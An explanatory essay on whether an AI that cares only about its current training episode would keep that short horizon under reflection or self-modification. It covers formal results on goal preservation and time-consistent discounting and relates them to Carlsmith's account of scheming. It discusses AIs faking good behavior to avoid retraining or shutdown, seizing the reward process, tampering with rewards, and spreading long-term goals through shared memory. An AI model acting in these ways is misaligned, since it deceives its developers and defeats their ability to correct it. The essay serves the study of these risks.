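# Would an AI that cares only about its current episode keep that short horizon on reflection?

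## What an episode-bounded preference is and what it would mean to keep it

Developers train many AI systems in episodes, stretches of activity such as one game or one conversation, and score what the system did in each. A system trained this way may come to care only about what happens before the current episode ends. Such a preference is called episode-bounded. AI safety researchers disagree about whether it would last once the system could think at length about its values or rewrite itself. The disagreement matters in practice because the best-known account of how an AI might come to deceive its developers assumes that the AI cares about what happens after the episode ends.

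### Training by reward, and two senses of "episode"

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program assigns a number (the reward) to the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make better-rewarded behavior more likely. To find the adjustment, the algorithm computes a gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the parameters would raise the reward. No one writes a goal into the system. If it ends up with goals, they are ones that went along with well-rewarded behavior, and more than one goal may fit that description.

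In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behavior during training, Joe Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two senses of "episode." The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures the system to care about consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no training adjustment responded to later consequences, but it can be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user.

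The two often coincide, because developers tend to give reward at the end of such a unit and then reset the environment. But they can differ, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Each day an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If training teaches the agent to give, it has been pushing the agent to look past the day, even if the developers call each day an episode. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with simple agents. Under a standard policy-gradient method, the agents learned to take the 1. Under Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring, some agents ended up giving almost 90 percent of the time, even though the algorithm gave no weight to reward from later days. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that usually gives will also usually receive 10 units from the day before,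 which raises its estimate of the reward from giving.

Selection on top of ordinary training can have a similar effect. Suppose developers have a thousand agents play a hundred games of StarCraft each and keep only the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could deliberately lose early games to do better in the final one would have an advantage, so the selection would favor planning across games.

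Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the incentivized episode, the sense that matters for the question of horizons. He admits that its boundaries are hard to draw. For example, a supervisor might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to raise a company's profit over many years. Carlsmith still counts the long-term profit as beyond the episode, because training adjusts the model in response to the supervisor's forecast, before the profits have happened. So trainers can, in principle, use short episodes to produce a system that plans for the long term.

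*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a newer definition, in which an episode is the set of actions that share reward with the current action. One transcript can hold several episodes. If a model does a task and then gets separate reward for checking its work, the checking is a separate episode. Work spread over many transcripts can also be a single episode if one reward covers all of it. The length of an episode therefore depends partly on what the AI believes about its situation. An AI that believes its whole deployment is one long episode can plan far ahead and still have an episode-bounded preference.

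### Coins on this episode, coins over all time

Carlsmith's running example is a model that developers train to gather as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or it might learn to want coins over all time. Wanting coins over all time is a beyond-episode goal, which means it gives weight to what happens after the current episode.

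If c₁ is the number of coins gathered in the first minute, c₂ the number in the second, and so on, then the episode-bounded goal for a ten-minute episode ranks actions by c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀. The beyond-episode goal ranks them by the same sum continued without end. The rankings agree on actions that affect only the first ten terms, so reward does not distinguish the two goals there. They disagree when the model can give up coins during the episode for more coins after it. A model with the beyond-episode goal would take that trade and lose reward, and the training algorithm would then adjust it away from such trades. But if training seldom offers the trade, either goal can survive. Evolution is a loose precedent. It has run for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for effects a trillion years out, yet some people aim at effects on that scale.

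An episode-bounded goal need not refer to time. A model might care that its answer to a user is honest and care about nothing that follows from the answer, without ever thinking about when the episode ends. Carlsmith counts this as a within-episode goal. A deadline does not make a goal episode-bounded, because a model given five minutes for a math problem may still want the problem solved after the five minutes are up. In Carlsmith's example, such a model spends its time writing an impassioned letter calling on the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it thinks this is more likely to get the problem solved than working on it directly. Training would penalize the letter, even though the goal behind it sounds as modest as "solve this problem."

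Carlsmith defines episodes in calendar time, but a model might learn to think of time differently, such as a budget of 100 clicks or a number of steps in a simulation that runs at varying speeds. It is unclear how such a budget would carry over to the outside world. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it is limited to the episode's span of calendar time.

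Much of the literature calls such preferences "myopic", but the word doesn't always mean the same thing. *Non-myopia stories*, a survey of ways an AI could acquire a longer horizon, applies it to any model that cares only about the current training episode. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a formal treatment of AIs that let their developers change their goals, applies it to a goal with a discount factor (γ) of zero. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay, so at γ = 0 only the immediate step counts. An episode-bounded agent can look much further ahead. If its episode lasts six months, it may plan in detail for month five.

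### Why scheming needs a long horizon

Scheming means behaving well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed AI would scheme if it were somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long real-world tasks. He says that to scheme, a model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about consequences after the episode, and conclude that earning reward now is a good way to get power, for itself or for other AIs, that would help bring about those consequences.

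In the usual story, a model reaches that conclusion through goal-guarding, which means acting now to prevent its goals from being changed later. According to Carlsmith, a model with a beyond-episode goal is more likely to achieve it if agents who share that goal survive and hold power in the future. If the model earns high reward, training is less likely to alter its goals, so the goals it ends up with are closer to its current ones. If it also expects agents with those final goals to have enough power, good behavior in training is worthwhile. Carlsmith doubts parts of this story, particularly whether good behavior would keep the goals intact. But the story requires the model to have a beyond-episode goal in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, which he treats as the canonical statement, also starts from an objective that "extends across parameter updates."

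Two research models illustrate the difference. One has learned to follow its curiosity on the current episode, even where that means being dishonest. It will do so whenever it can, though it knows that it will lose reward and that training may give its successors other goals. The other wants to follow its curiosity over all time. It may hold back, since revealing this goal could get it retrained or shut down. Developers can discover the first model's problem with an ordinary test, but the second model may pass the same test. Carlsmith similarly argues that if no takeover could succeed for at least six months, an AI that cares only about a shorter episode has no motive to help prepare one. It might even report other AIs' plans, if reporting earned it reward before the episode ended.

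A short horizon does not make an AI safe by itself. A reward-seeker, an AI whose final goal is reward on the current episode, can still deceive people to get that reward, and on a long enough episode it might try to seize control of the reward process. But a short horizon does remove a main motive for patient deception, for as long as the AI keeps that horizon.

### Reflection, self-modification and reflective stability

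Reflection is one of two kinds of event that could end an episode-bounded preference. It is an agent's reasoning about what it values and whether to keep valuing it. Even a model that considers the real purpose of its task halfway through a long job is doing some reflection.

The other is self-modification, which is any act by which an agent changes its own later goals or ways of deciding. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes it as the ability to alter the components that govern one's own learning and decision-making, including the rule for which changes to accept. An agent can do this by editing text as well as code. The experiments in *Layered Mutability* (2026) use two versions of an agent's written self-description, one favoring care and openness about uncertainty and the other favoring speed and few caveats. A separate phase fills the agent's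 memory with repeated remarks from a user who dislikes long analysis. An agent that can write such notes for its own later use can change what it will aim at without changing its parameters. An agent can also modify itself through training, by acting now in ways that affect how the training algorithm adjusts it.

A preference is reflectively stable if the agent keeps it after reflection and when free to change itself. The standard definition is a little stricter. According to *Reflective stability*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, an agent is stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. The entry uses the example of a satisficer, an agent content with any plan whose expected value clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, which always takes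 the plan with the highest expected value, because building one would clear the threshold too. Satisficing therefore fails the stricter test, even though a satisficer can endorse a copy of itself.

The difference between those tests matters for short horizons. An agent that does not care what its successors want has no reason to build, or to avoid building, a successor with a longer horizon. Its horizon is unstable on the strict definition, but in practice it might last as long as nothing disturbs it.

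A well-known argument says that agents that care about the future will keep their preferences. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees that he would then kill people. Similarly, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible will keep wanting them, because there would be fewer paperclips if it stopped. The argument depends on consequences that come after the preferences change. If the agent cares about none of those consequences, the argument needs another basis.

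### Three questions that run together

People who ask whether a short horizon would last may mean any of three things. The coin collector with its ten-minute episode can illustrate all three.

Reflective stability is about whether the AI would choose to change its own horizon. Suppose it could press a button that makes it value coins for all time. Whether it would press the button depends on whether anything it now wants, or comes to believe by thinking about its wants, gives it a reason to.

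Another question is whether the AI would resist a change that came from elsewhere, such as retraining by its developers or notes that another AI leaves in a shared memory. *Corrigibility Transformation* models such cases by treating the agent's goal as part of the state of the world. The developer can update the goal, and the agent can accept or refuse the update. An agent may have a reason to refuse if it values keeping its goal as an end in itself, or if keeping the goal helps achieve it. The coin collector may have neither reason, in which case it might never press the button itself but let anyone else press it.

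An AI might act for the long term even if its horizon stays the same. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that cares only about how many stamps it collects today. Someone offers it stamps now if it can guarantee payment tomorrow, so it arranges for money to be in the account tomorrow. To an onlooker, this looks like concern for tomorrow. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls the general pattern "non-myopic actions from myopic motivations."

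The answers can differ for the same agent, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the others. If a model prepares for next week, that doesn't show that its goal extends that far. A model that would never lengthen its own horizon may still end up with a longer one because it did nothing to prevent the change.

### The two sides

Some expect the short horizon to last because an agent reflects with the values it already has, and one that cares only about the current episode does not care what its later selves want. It may learn a lot by thinking about the far future without gaining a reason to care about it. Rebuilding itself to care would take effort that it could put into the current episode. Reflection also does not always lead to longer horizons in humans, the only reflective creatures we can study. Carlsmith observes that thoughtful people still often choose to focus on short-term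 goals.

The other side expects the horizon to widen. Some ways of discounting the future make an agent disagree with its own later choices, which gives it a reason to modify itself. Even a weak long-term motive alongside the short-term ones may take over when the agent plans its own future. Or the agent may come to think that a cutoff at the end of an episode is arbitrary. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which Alex Mallen published in May 2026, adds a worry about deployed AIs. A model that has only ever sought reward may find itself in a situation that plainly offers none, start to ask what it wants, and reach an answer no one predicted. It might be enough for this to happen in one of many running copies. A copy with a long-term goal has a motive to spread it through shared memory, and copies that care only about current reward are less inclined to guard against that.

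The eight cases relevant to this dispute run roughly from the most idealized agents to the least. The first cases involve agents whose preferences fit in a formula, so we can work out exactly what they would choose. The next cases deal with errors, mixed motives and philosophical doubts about time limits. The last cases concern trained models in deployment and experiments on today's language models.

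## An agent whose concern ends at a fixed moment

The coin collector with its ten-minute episode might change its own horizon if it expected different goals to get it more of what it wants. It might also do so if its preferences at different moments conflicted, because it would then have a reason to restrict its later choices. Existing mathematics covers both possibilities.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

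The usual argument that agents protect their goals, which the Gandhi example illustrates, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would guard its utility function, the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is, because it would judge any change to that function by its current one. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent whose goal is changed by a malicious arsonist to burning books.

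Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent with the odd goal of containing a utility function whose value is zero would best achieve it by rewriting its function. If storing the function takes a lot of resources, an agent might delete parts it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and lets others see it, so that they will be afraid to harm the agent. This agent gains from the change because others react to its goals, which could happen to an agent with any horizon.

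Omohundro also expected a self-improving AI to look for flaws in its preferences and repair them. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Preferences that shift over time can cause similar waste. So an agent that wants to protect its goals may still have a reason to change its horizon if the horizon is a flaw of this kind.

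### Which agents keep their goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

In their model, the agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation from the environment. Each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that wants to keep its current utility function chooses it again. The model exaggerates the agent's power over itself, since the agent can make any change at any time. But if an agent with that much freedom keeps its goals, one with less freedom should too.

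A utility function u gives each history of actions and observations a score from 0 to 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let h₁ be the history after one step, h₂ the history after two, and so on. The agent starts with the utility function u₁ and chooses u₂, u₃ and later ones as it acts. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents.

A "hedonistic" agent maximizes the expected value of u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, so it scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. It does best by adopting a function that gives every history a score of 1, because its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it submit a new utility function as if it were a move. A hedonistic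 agent would use the bug and no longer try to win at chess.

An "ignorant" agent maximizes u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, so it judges the whole future by its present goals. But it predicts its later actions as if it would keep following its present policy (its rule for choosing actions) even after changing itself. It therefore sees no difference between changing itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

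A "realistic" agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it predicts its later actions from the policies that will actually choose them. If it found the bug in the chess interface, it would foresee that a successor satisfied with any result would win fewer games. Winning fewer games is worse according to u₁, so the agent would not use the bug.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally by u₁, every later version of it will also choose optimally by u₁. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose today's version chooses optimally but hands over to a version that would choose badly after some possible observation. Today's version could then have expected a higher score by keeping its present policy, so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

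*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states that an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function, and can predict that an action would alter the function, will never take that action. Everitt and colleagues proved something slightly weaker. A realistic agent may still change itself in ways that make no difference by u₁, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It may also tamper with the chess program to receive rewards for games it did not win, because that changes its observations but not its utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do.

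An agent with an end date has much more freedom to make changes that don't matter by u₁. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their model allows it, since a utility function can depend on how many steps have gone by. Let u₁ score coins until minute ten and give zero to everything afterwards. Suppose that in minute three the collector could start to value coins for all time. It might then spend minutes four to ten building a machine that will mint coins for years. By its present goal, it would lose seven minutes' worth of coins, so a realistic collector would refuse. After minute ten, however, every course of action scores zero, so every successor is optimal by u₁, including one that cares about the next thousand years. In minute three the collector might even accept a goal that uses later coins only to break ties, because it would lose no coins before minute ten by doing so.

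### Preferences that agree over time

The collector's preferences could still conflict from one moment to the next. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed, they would rather take the $100 than wait a day for the $110. Their plan changed although they learned nothing new. Such preferences are called time-inconsistent.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) worked out exactly which preferences avoid the problem. In their model, an agent at time k gives weight d(k, t) to a reward at time t, so the weights can change as the agent gets older. At time k, the agent ranks its plans by d(k, k) × the reward at time k, plus d(k, k+1) × the reward at time k+1, and so on. The discount matrix is the table of these weights, with one column for each time k. It is time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent at any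 later time would still make the choices it had planned.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

So the agent's later weights must be the original weights, all multiplied by the same positive number. This is also enough, because the multiplication doesn't change the ranking of plans.

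The agent is sure to keep to its plans only if its later weights are a rescaled version of its earlier ones. Suppose that at time 1 it gives weight 1 to rewards on Monday and 0.5 to rewards on Tuesday. It is then indifferent between a reward of 0.5 on Monday and a reward of 1 on Tuesday, because both come to 0.5. If the ratio between the two weights is no longer two to one when Monday arrives, the agent will prefer one of these rewards. Had the other reward been slightly larger, the agent would have planned to take it and then changed its mind on Monday. Lattimore and Hutter apply this test to every pair of times to show that all the weights must be rescaled by the same factor.

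An agent whose concern ends at a fixed moment passes the test. The collector gives weight 1 to coins up to minute ten and 0 to later coins. These weights never change, so α_k is always 1. If it can have three coins in minute nine or five coins in minute twelve, it chooses the three coins whenever it is asked. At minute nine it looks only one minute ahead, but the end point is still minute ten. An agent whose horizon always stays ten minutes ahead fails the test, because its end point keeps moving.

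Lattimore and Hutter call this arrangement fixed lifetime discounting. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) use it in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* because it keeps their agents time-consistent. Their agent cares about everything up to the end of its lifetime and nothing after, when they assume it has been retired. The theorem does not apply after that point, because it requires every column to have at least one positive weight on a future time.

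The strongest case for a stable short horizon is an agent that has a single end date and is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Because it has a single end date, it has no conflict with its later selves that it could fix by modifying itself. Because it is also realistic, it has a reason to keep its goal until that date.

### When a new episode begins

Most trained systems run for more than one episode. When a new episode starts, the system cares about that one instead of the previous one. Lattimore and Hutter do not treat this case, so what follows is a derivation from their definitions.

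Let every episode last H steps. The agent at time k gives weight 1 to a reward at time t if k and t fall in the same episode, and weight 0 otherwise. With two-minute episodes, the discount matrix begins like this:

| Weight on coins in | Agent at minute 1 | Agent at minute 2 | Agent at minute 3 | Agent at minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 1 | past | past | past |
| Minute 2 | 1 | 1 | past | past |
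| Minute 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | past |
| Minute 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These preferences are time-inconsistent. At minute 1 the agent gives weight 0 to coins in minute 3, and at minute 3 it gives them weight 1. Under the theorem, consistency would require a number α for which α × 0 = 1, and no such number exists. If the agent can choose freely in minute 1 whether to get one coin or five in minute 3, it doesn't care which when it chooses, but by minute 3 it prefers five.

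Time-inconsistency usually gives an agent a reason to bind its later selves. We can check whether it does here using Lattimore and Hutter's measure, regret. Regret is the best total the agent could achieve minus the total it will actually achieve as its weights change, with both totals calculated using its first set of weights. It measures how much the first self loses because later selves have other priorities.

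In the episodic case, the first self counts only the rewards from steps 1 to H. The agent makes every decision up to step H with the same weights, so it carries out the first self's plan or one equally good. From step H + 1 on, it decides with different weights, but by then it has received all the rewards the first self counted, so the regret is zero.

Suppose the first self could give up some reward, ε, in the current episode to control what its successors will want. It would lose ε and gain nothing, so it would refuse for any ε above zero. The self in each later episode would refuse for the same reason.

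Lattimore and Hutter also give a general upper limit on regret, based on how much the weights differ from one time to the next. Here the limit is at least 2H if the last step of the episode matters at all, although the whole episode can yield a reward of at most H. The weights change about as sharply as they can, but the first self still loses nothing. The people choosing between $100 and $110 have a conflict because they care about both sums at both times and weigh them differently. The episodic agent has no such conflict between episodes, because its selves from different episodes never care about the same coin.

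In its first episode, the collector would sell for a single coin the tools it will need in the second. Over both episodes, this is a terrible deal. The later self would agree and may have reason to complain, but it would exist only after the sale. Omohundro defines exploitation as a loss of resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values. The first self would get a coin that it wanted, so by this definition it would not be exploited.

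### Indifference to the successor's horizon

The derivation supports the claim that an agent that cares only about its current episode has no reason to care what its later selves want, but it doesn't show that the agent wants them to have short horizons.

Suppose the button that makes the collector value coins for all time takes effect only from the next episode. If pressing it costs a coin, the collector won't press it. If pressing it is free, the collector has no reason either way. If someone offers the collector one coin now to press it, the collector will. Gandhi would refuse his pill even for a large payment, but the collector doesn't care what its successor will do.

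The agent also wouldn't spend a coin to stop someone else from pressing the button. Its short horizon persists across episodes only because whatever produced it keeps producing it, as when developers run the same model again. The agent's indifference could let small changes build up over many episodes, which is a separate case.

An agent partway through an episode still cares about changes to its goals that would take effect before the episode ends, because they could reduce the reward it gets in that episode. An AI that believes its whole deployment is one episode may therefore protect its goals for months, just as an agent with a long horizon would.

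### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge Omohundro's argument at a more basic level, arguing that rationality does not require any agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed at anything before the change and no longer has the goal afterward.

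In a critic's simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day and does not press the button. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half-painted. On their view, she was not irrational on either day.

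The critic, writing in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she keeps the goal, but she lets the goal go anyway. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply, which they call the "delay objection." They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive your later self of the means to your end. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then happens when the agent no longer has the goal. The critic answered that Marian's failure happens earlier, while she still has the goal, because means-rationality requires people to take the necessary steps toward their ends and she skips one.

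Another reader suspected that Southan and colleagues had rediscovered the hedonistic agent, which scores the future by the goals it will have then. Southan denied this. He thought an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat failures as irrelevant if they come after it has dropped the goal. That is easier to accept for a goal that one can only fail at, such as never turning down cake, than for a goal of collecting as many coins as possible before minute ten. A collector that drops the coin goal in minute three will have fewer coins by minute ten, which is a worse result by the goal it had when it made the choice. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would count the lost coins and keep the goal.

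Southan claims only that an AI would not be making a mistake in means-rationality if it abandoned its goal. He doesn't predict that AIs will do this, and he accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality still biases them toward keeping those desires. This is compatible with Southan's claim, because instrumental rationality can favor keeping a desire without requiring it.

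For an episode-bounded agent, the dispute matters only for changes that take effect before the episode ends. Both sides agree about later changes, because the agent's goal gives it no reason to object to them. One participant in the discussion argued that the timing problem applies only to extremely myopic agents. An agent that plans even two steps ahead has a reason to keep its goal, since a different goal could make it take a bad second step. The participant gave the exception of a short-sighted paperclip maker that has run out of materials and can't plan to get more. Nothing it does will produce a paperclip, so it loses no paperclips by changing its goal. A coin collector at the end of its episode is in the same position.

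Southan replied that whether the agent is myopic makes no difference to the argument. If he is right, means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its horizon, whether that horizon is short or long.

### Whether a sharp cutoff is natural

Short horizons might be rare among capable agents, but an agent that had one might still keep it. In online debates, some AI safety researchers have argued that a capable agent with a sharp cutoff would merely have unusual preferences. One said that even an agent that cared only about the next hundred-millionth of a second could be rational and competent. People have limited preferences too, such as wanting to eat ice cream in the next half hour without caring much about ice cream after that.

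An opponent objected that preferences with a finite horizon are time-inconsistent, which many people would consider irrational. The two sides turned out to be discussing different agents. One side meant an agent that cares about the next five seconds and, two seconds later, about the three that remain, while the other meant an agent that always cares about the next five seconds. They then agreed that the agent with the moving horizon seems less rational, which is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

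The opponent also pointed out that an agent can only infer the time from what it has seen. The reply was that an agent can want an Olympic medal even though it can't directly observe whether it has won one. But an agent that is unsure when its episode ends will give some weight to rewards that might fall outside it. If the collector sees a 10 percent chance that the episode will run past minute ten, it should value a coin in minute eleven at a tenth of a coin now.

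One researcher raises a separate objection, that a capable agent with a short horizon is possible but very unnatural. Even an agent with short-term goals will learn to think of a rock as a lasting object, because that is the easiest way to deal with rocks, and so its model of the rock will cover far more time than its goals do. The researcher thinks the same happens with planning. The skills needed to make things happen soon also work for making things happen later, and nobody knows how to separate thinking about long-term results from caring about them. If we searched for programs that can think about the long term, the researcher expects that the first thousand we found would care about it too.

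Others replied that an agent can know that a rock will last for centuries without caring what happens to it. Plenty of clever people are short-sighted. An agent could prefer one paperclip now to a hundred a minute later, however intelligent it was. Someone else suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should match facts about the world, such as how fast paperclips decay or the rate of interest. But those facts only help the agent work out how many paperclips it could have later, not how much it should want them.

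The argument from planning is mainly about which agents training is likely to produce. It makes an agent that puts no weight on anything after the episode seem less likely to exist, because an agent that learned to plan well might end up with a small weight instead of the exact zero used in the derivation above. It does not give an agent whose weight is zero a reason to start caring about the future.

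## Agents whose horizon moves with them

An agent that always cares about only the next ten minutes has a sliding window. At noon it cares about everything up to 12:10, and at 12:05 about everything up to 12:15. Its noon self is indifferent to what happens at 12:12, but its 12:05 self is not, so the two can disagree about what to do. Some people expect such an agent to notice the disagreement and change itself to look further ahead. The mathematics mostly supports the claim that it has a motive to change itself. Whether it then looks further ahead depends on how it discounts the future, and an agent with a sliding window ends up with a shorter one.

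### The only discounting that survives the passage of time

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He found that the answer depends on whether the weight they give a date comes from the date itself or from its distance from the present. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday or because it is only a week away. The weight they give their birthday need not change as it approaches, but a weight based on distance does change, because the distance shrinks every day.

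Let w(s) be the weight an agent gives to a reward s days away. On Sunday, Monday is one day away and Tuesday is two, so the ratio of Tuesday's weight to Monday's is w(2)/w(1). On Monday, that ratio is w(1)/w(0). The agent is sure to keep to its plans only if the two ratios are equal. The same holds for later days, so every such ratio must equal the same number, k. If w(0) is 1, then w(s) = kˢ. This is geometric discounting, in which each extra day of delay removes the same share of a reward's value. Strotz proved the result for continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter derived it for discrete time steps from their theorem that the weights a consistent agent uses later are a rescaled copy of those it used earlier.

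A very short-sighted agent can pass this test, because steep discounting alone creates no inconsistency to repair. Suppose a reward loses half its value with every second of delay. A reward 100 seconds away has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰, so the agent would give up almost nothing now to get it. Someone in an online discussion proposed building test versions of advanced AI this way, because an AI would need far longer than 100 seconds to take over the world. But the agent's weight on the distant future never reaches zero, so it would still start a long-term plan if it had to give up nothing to do so.

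A sliding window fails the test. With a three-day window, the weights are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, so the ratios between neighboring days' weights are 1, 1 and then 0. In a footnote, Strotz allowed for this case, where the horizon moves forward as fast as the present.

### A reward postponed forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly a sliding window can serve an agent. Their agent values rewards at the current step and the next one equally, and ignores anything later. At each step it can either wait or collect a reward, after which there are no more. The reward at step t is t/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and 3/4 at step 3.

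At step 1, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. But at step 2, the 3/4 available at step 3 has come into its window, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never collects anything. Strotz describes a similar case, a miser who saves for a purchase and keeps putting it off.

A geometric agent does not have this problem. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. At step 1, the agent assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583 to collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it plans to collect at step 3. At step 3, collecting immediately is worth 0.75 and waiting another step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it collects as planned.

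In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran a similar comparison on simulated agents that knew exactly how their environment worked. At each step, an agent could take a reward of 4 or go without. If it went without for six steps in a row, it received 1,000. At all ten rates of geometric discounting they tried, the agents kept to the plan they had made a step earlier. They also tried eleven settings of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, but it never did. It earned 792 over 200 steps, while agents that went for the large reward earned 33,000.

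The agent kept to its plans at the other ten hyperbolic settings. An agent can therefore have inconsistent preferences and never face a choice that reveals them. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about game-playing programs, many of which search a fixed number of moves ahead and so have a sliding window. This seldom causes them serious trouble, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

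### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that a highly capable AI could well have such preferences and might rewrite itself to remove them. Their agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday.

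On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8 to the agent. The 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait. But on Tuesday the 16 is worth its full 16, and the 30 is worth only 30 × 1/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy do not consider this irrational by economists' usual definition, which requires an agent to have coherent preferences and act on them at each moment. But the Monday self can foresee a loss. Omohundro allowed that an agent might change its own goals to influence how other agents treat it, and Miller and Yampolskiy extend this to an agent's later selves, whose preferences differ from its own. They also argue that the Monday self cannot simply approve of what the Tuesday self will want, because it would then already have those preferences and there would be no conflict.

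The proposed change replaces the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the agent made the change. If the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The 16 available immediately gets a weight of 1/2 and is worth 8, and the 30 available a day later gets a weight of 1/3 and is worth 10. These are the values the agent gave them on Monday, so it waits. In effect, the change ties the agent's weights to calendar dates. By its Monday weights, the change raises the value of what it will receive from 8 to 10, so it would give up anything worth up to 2 to make the change.

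*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases the value it expects never chooses to alter its temporal discounting. An agent that discounts geometrically would also behave this way, because its later selves already make the choices it wants. However, the hyperbolic agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's example expects a strict gain from changing its discounting.

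Markets can remove the conflict when the reward is money. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically, whatever its own time preferences. On Tuesday it could choose the 30 and borrow against it. But an AI that wants reward at a particular moment may have nobody to borrow reward from.

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably, it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. That premise is true, but the argument is weak for trained systems because training does not pick a discount function at random. A system that learns to care about the current episode may learn a fixed end date.

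### Naive and sophisticated agents

The agent's motive to change also depends on how well it knows itself. Economists call an agent naive if it does not realize that its later selves will want something else, and sophisticated if it does. On Monday, a naive agent believes it will wait on Tuesday, so it sees no reason to rewrite anything. It may make the same mistake every week, like the person in Miller and Yampolskiy's example who always intends to clean their room tomorrow. Reflection could make a naive agent sophisticated, since the agent only has to notice that it keeps abandoning its plans.

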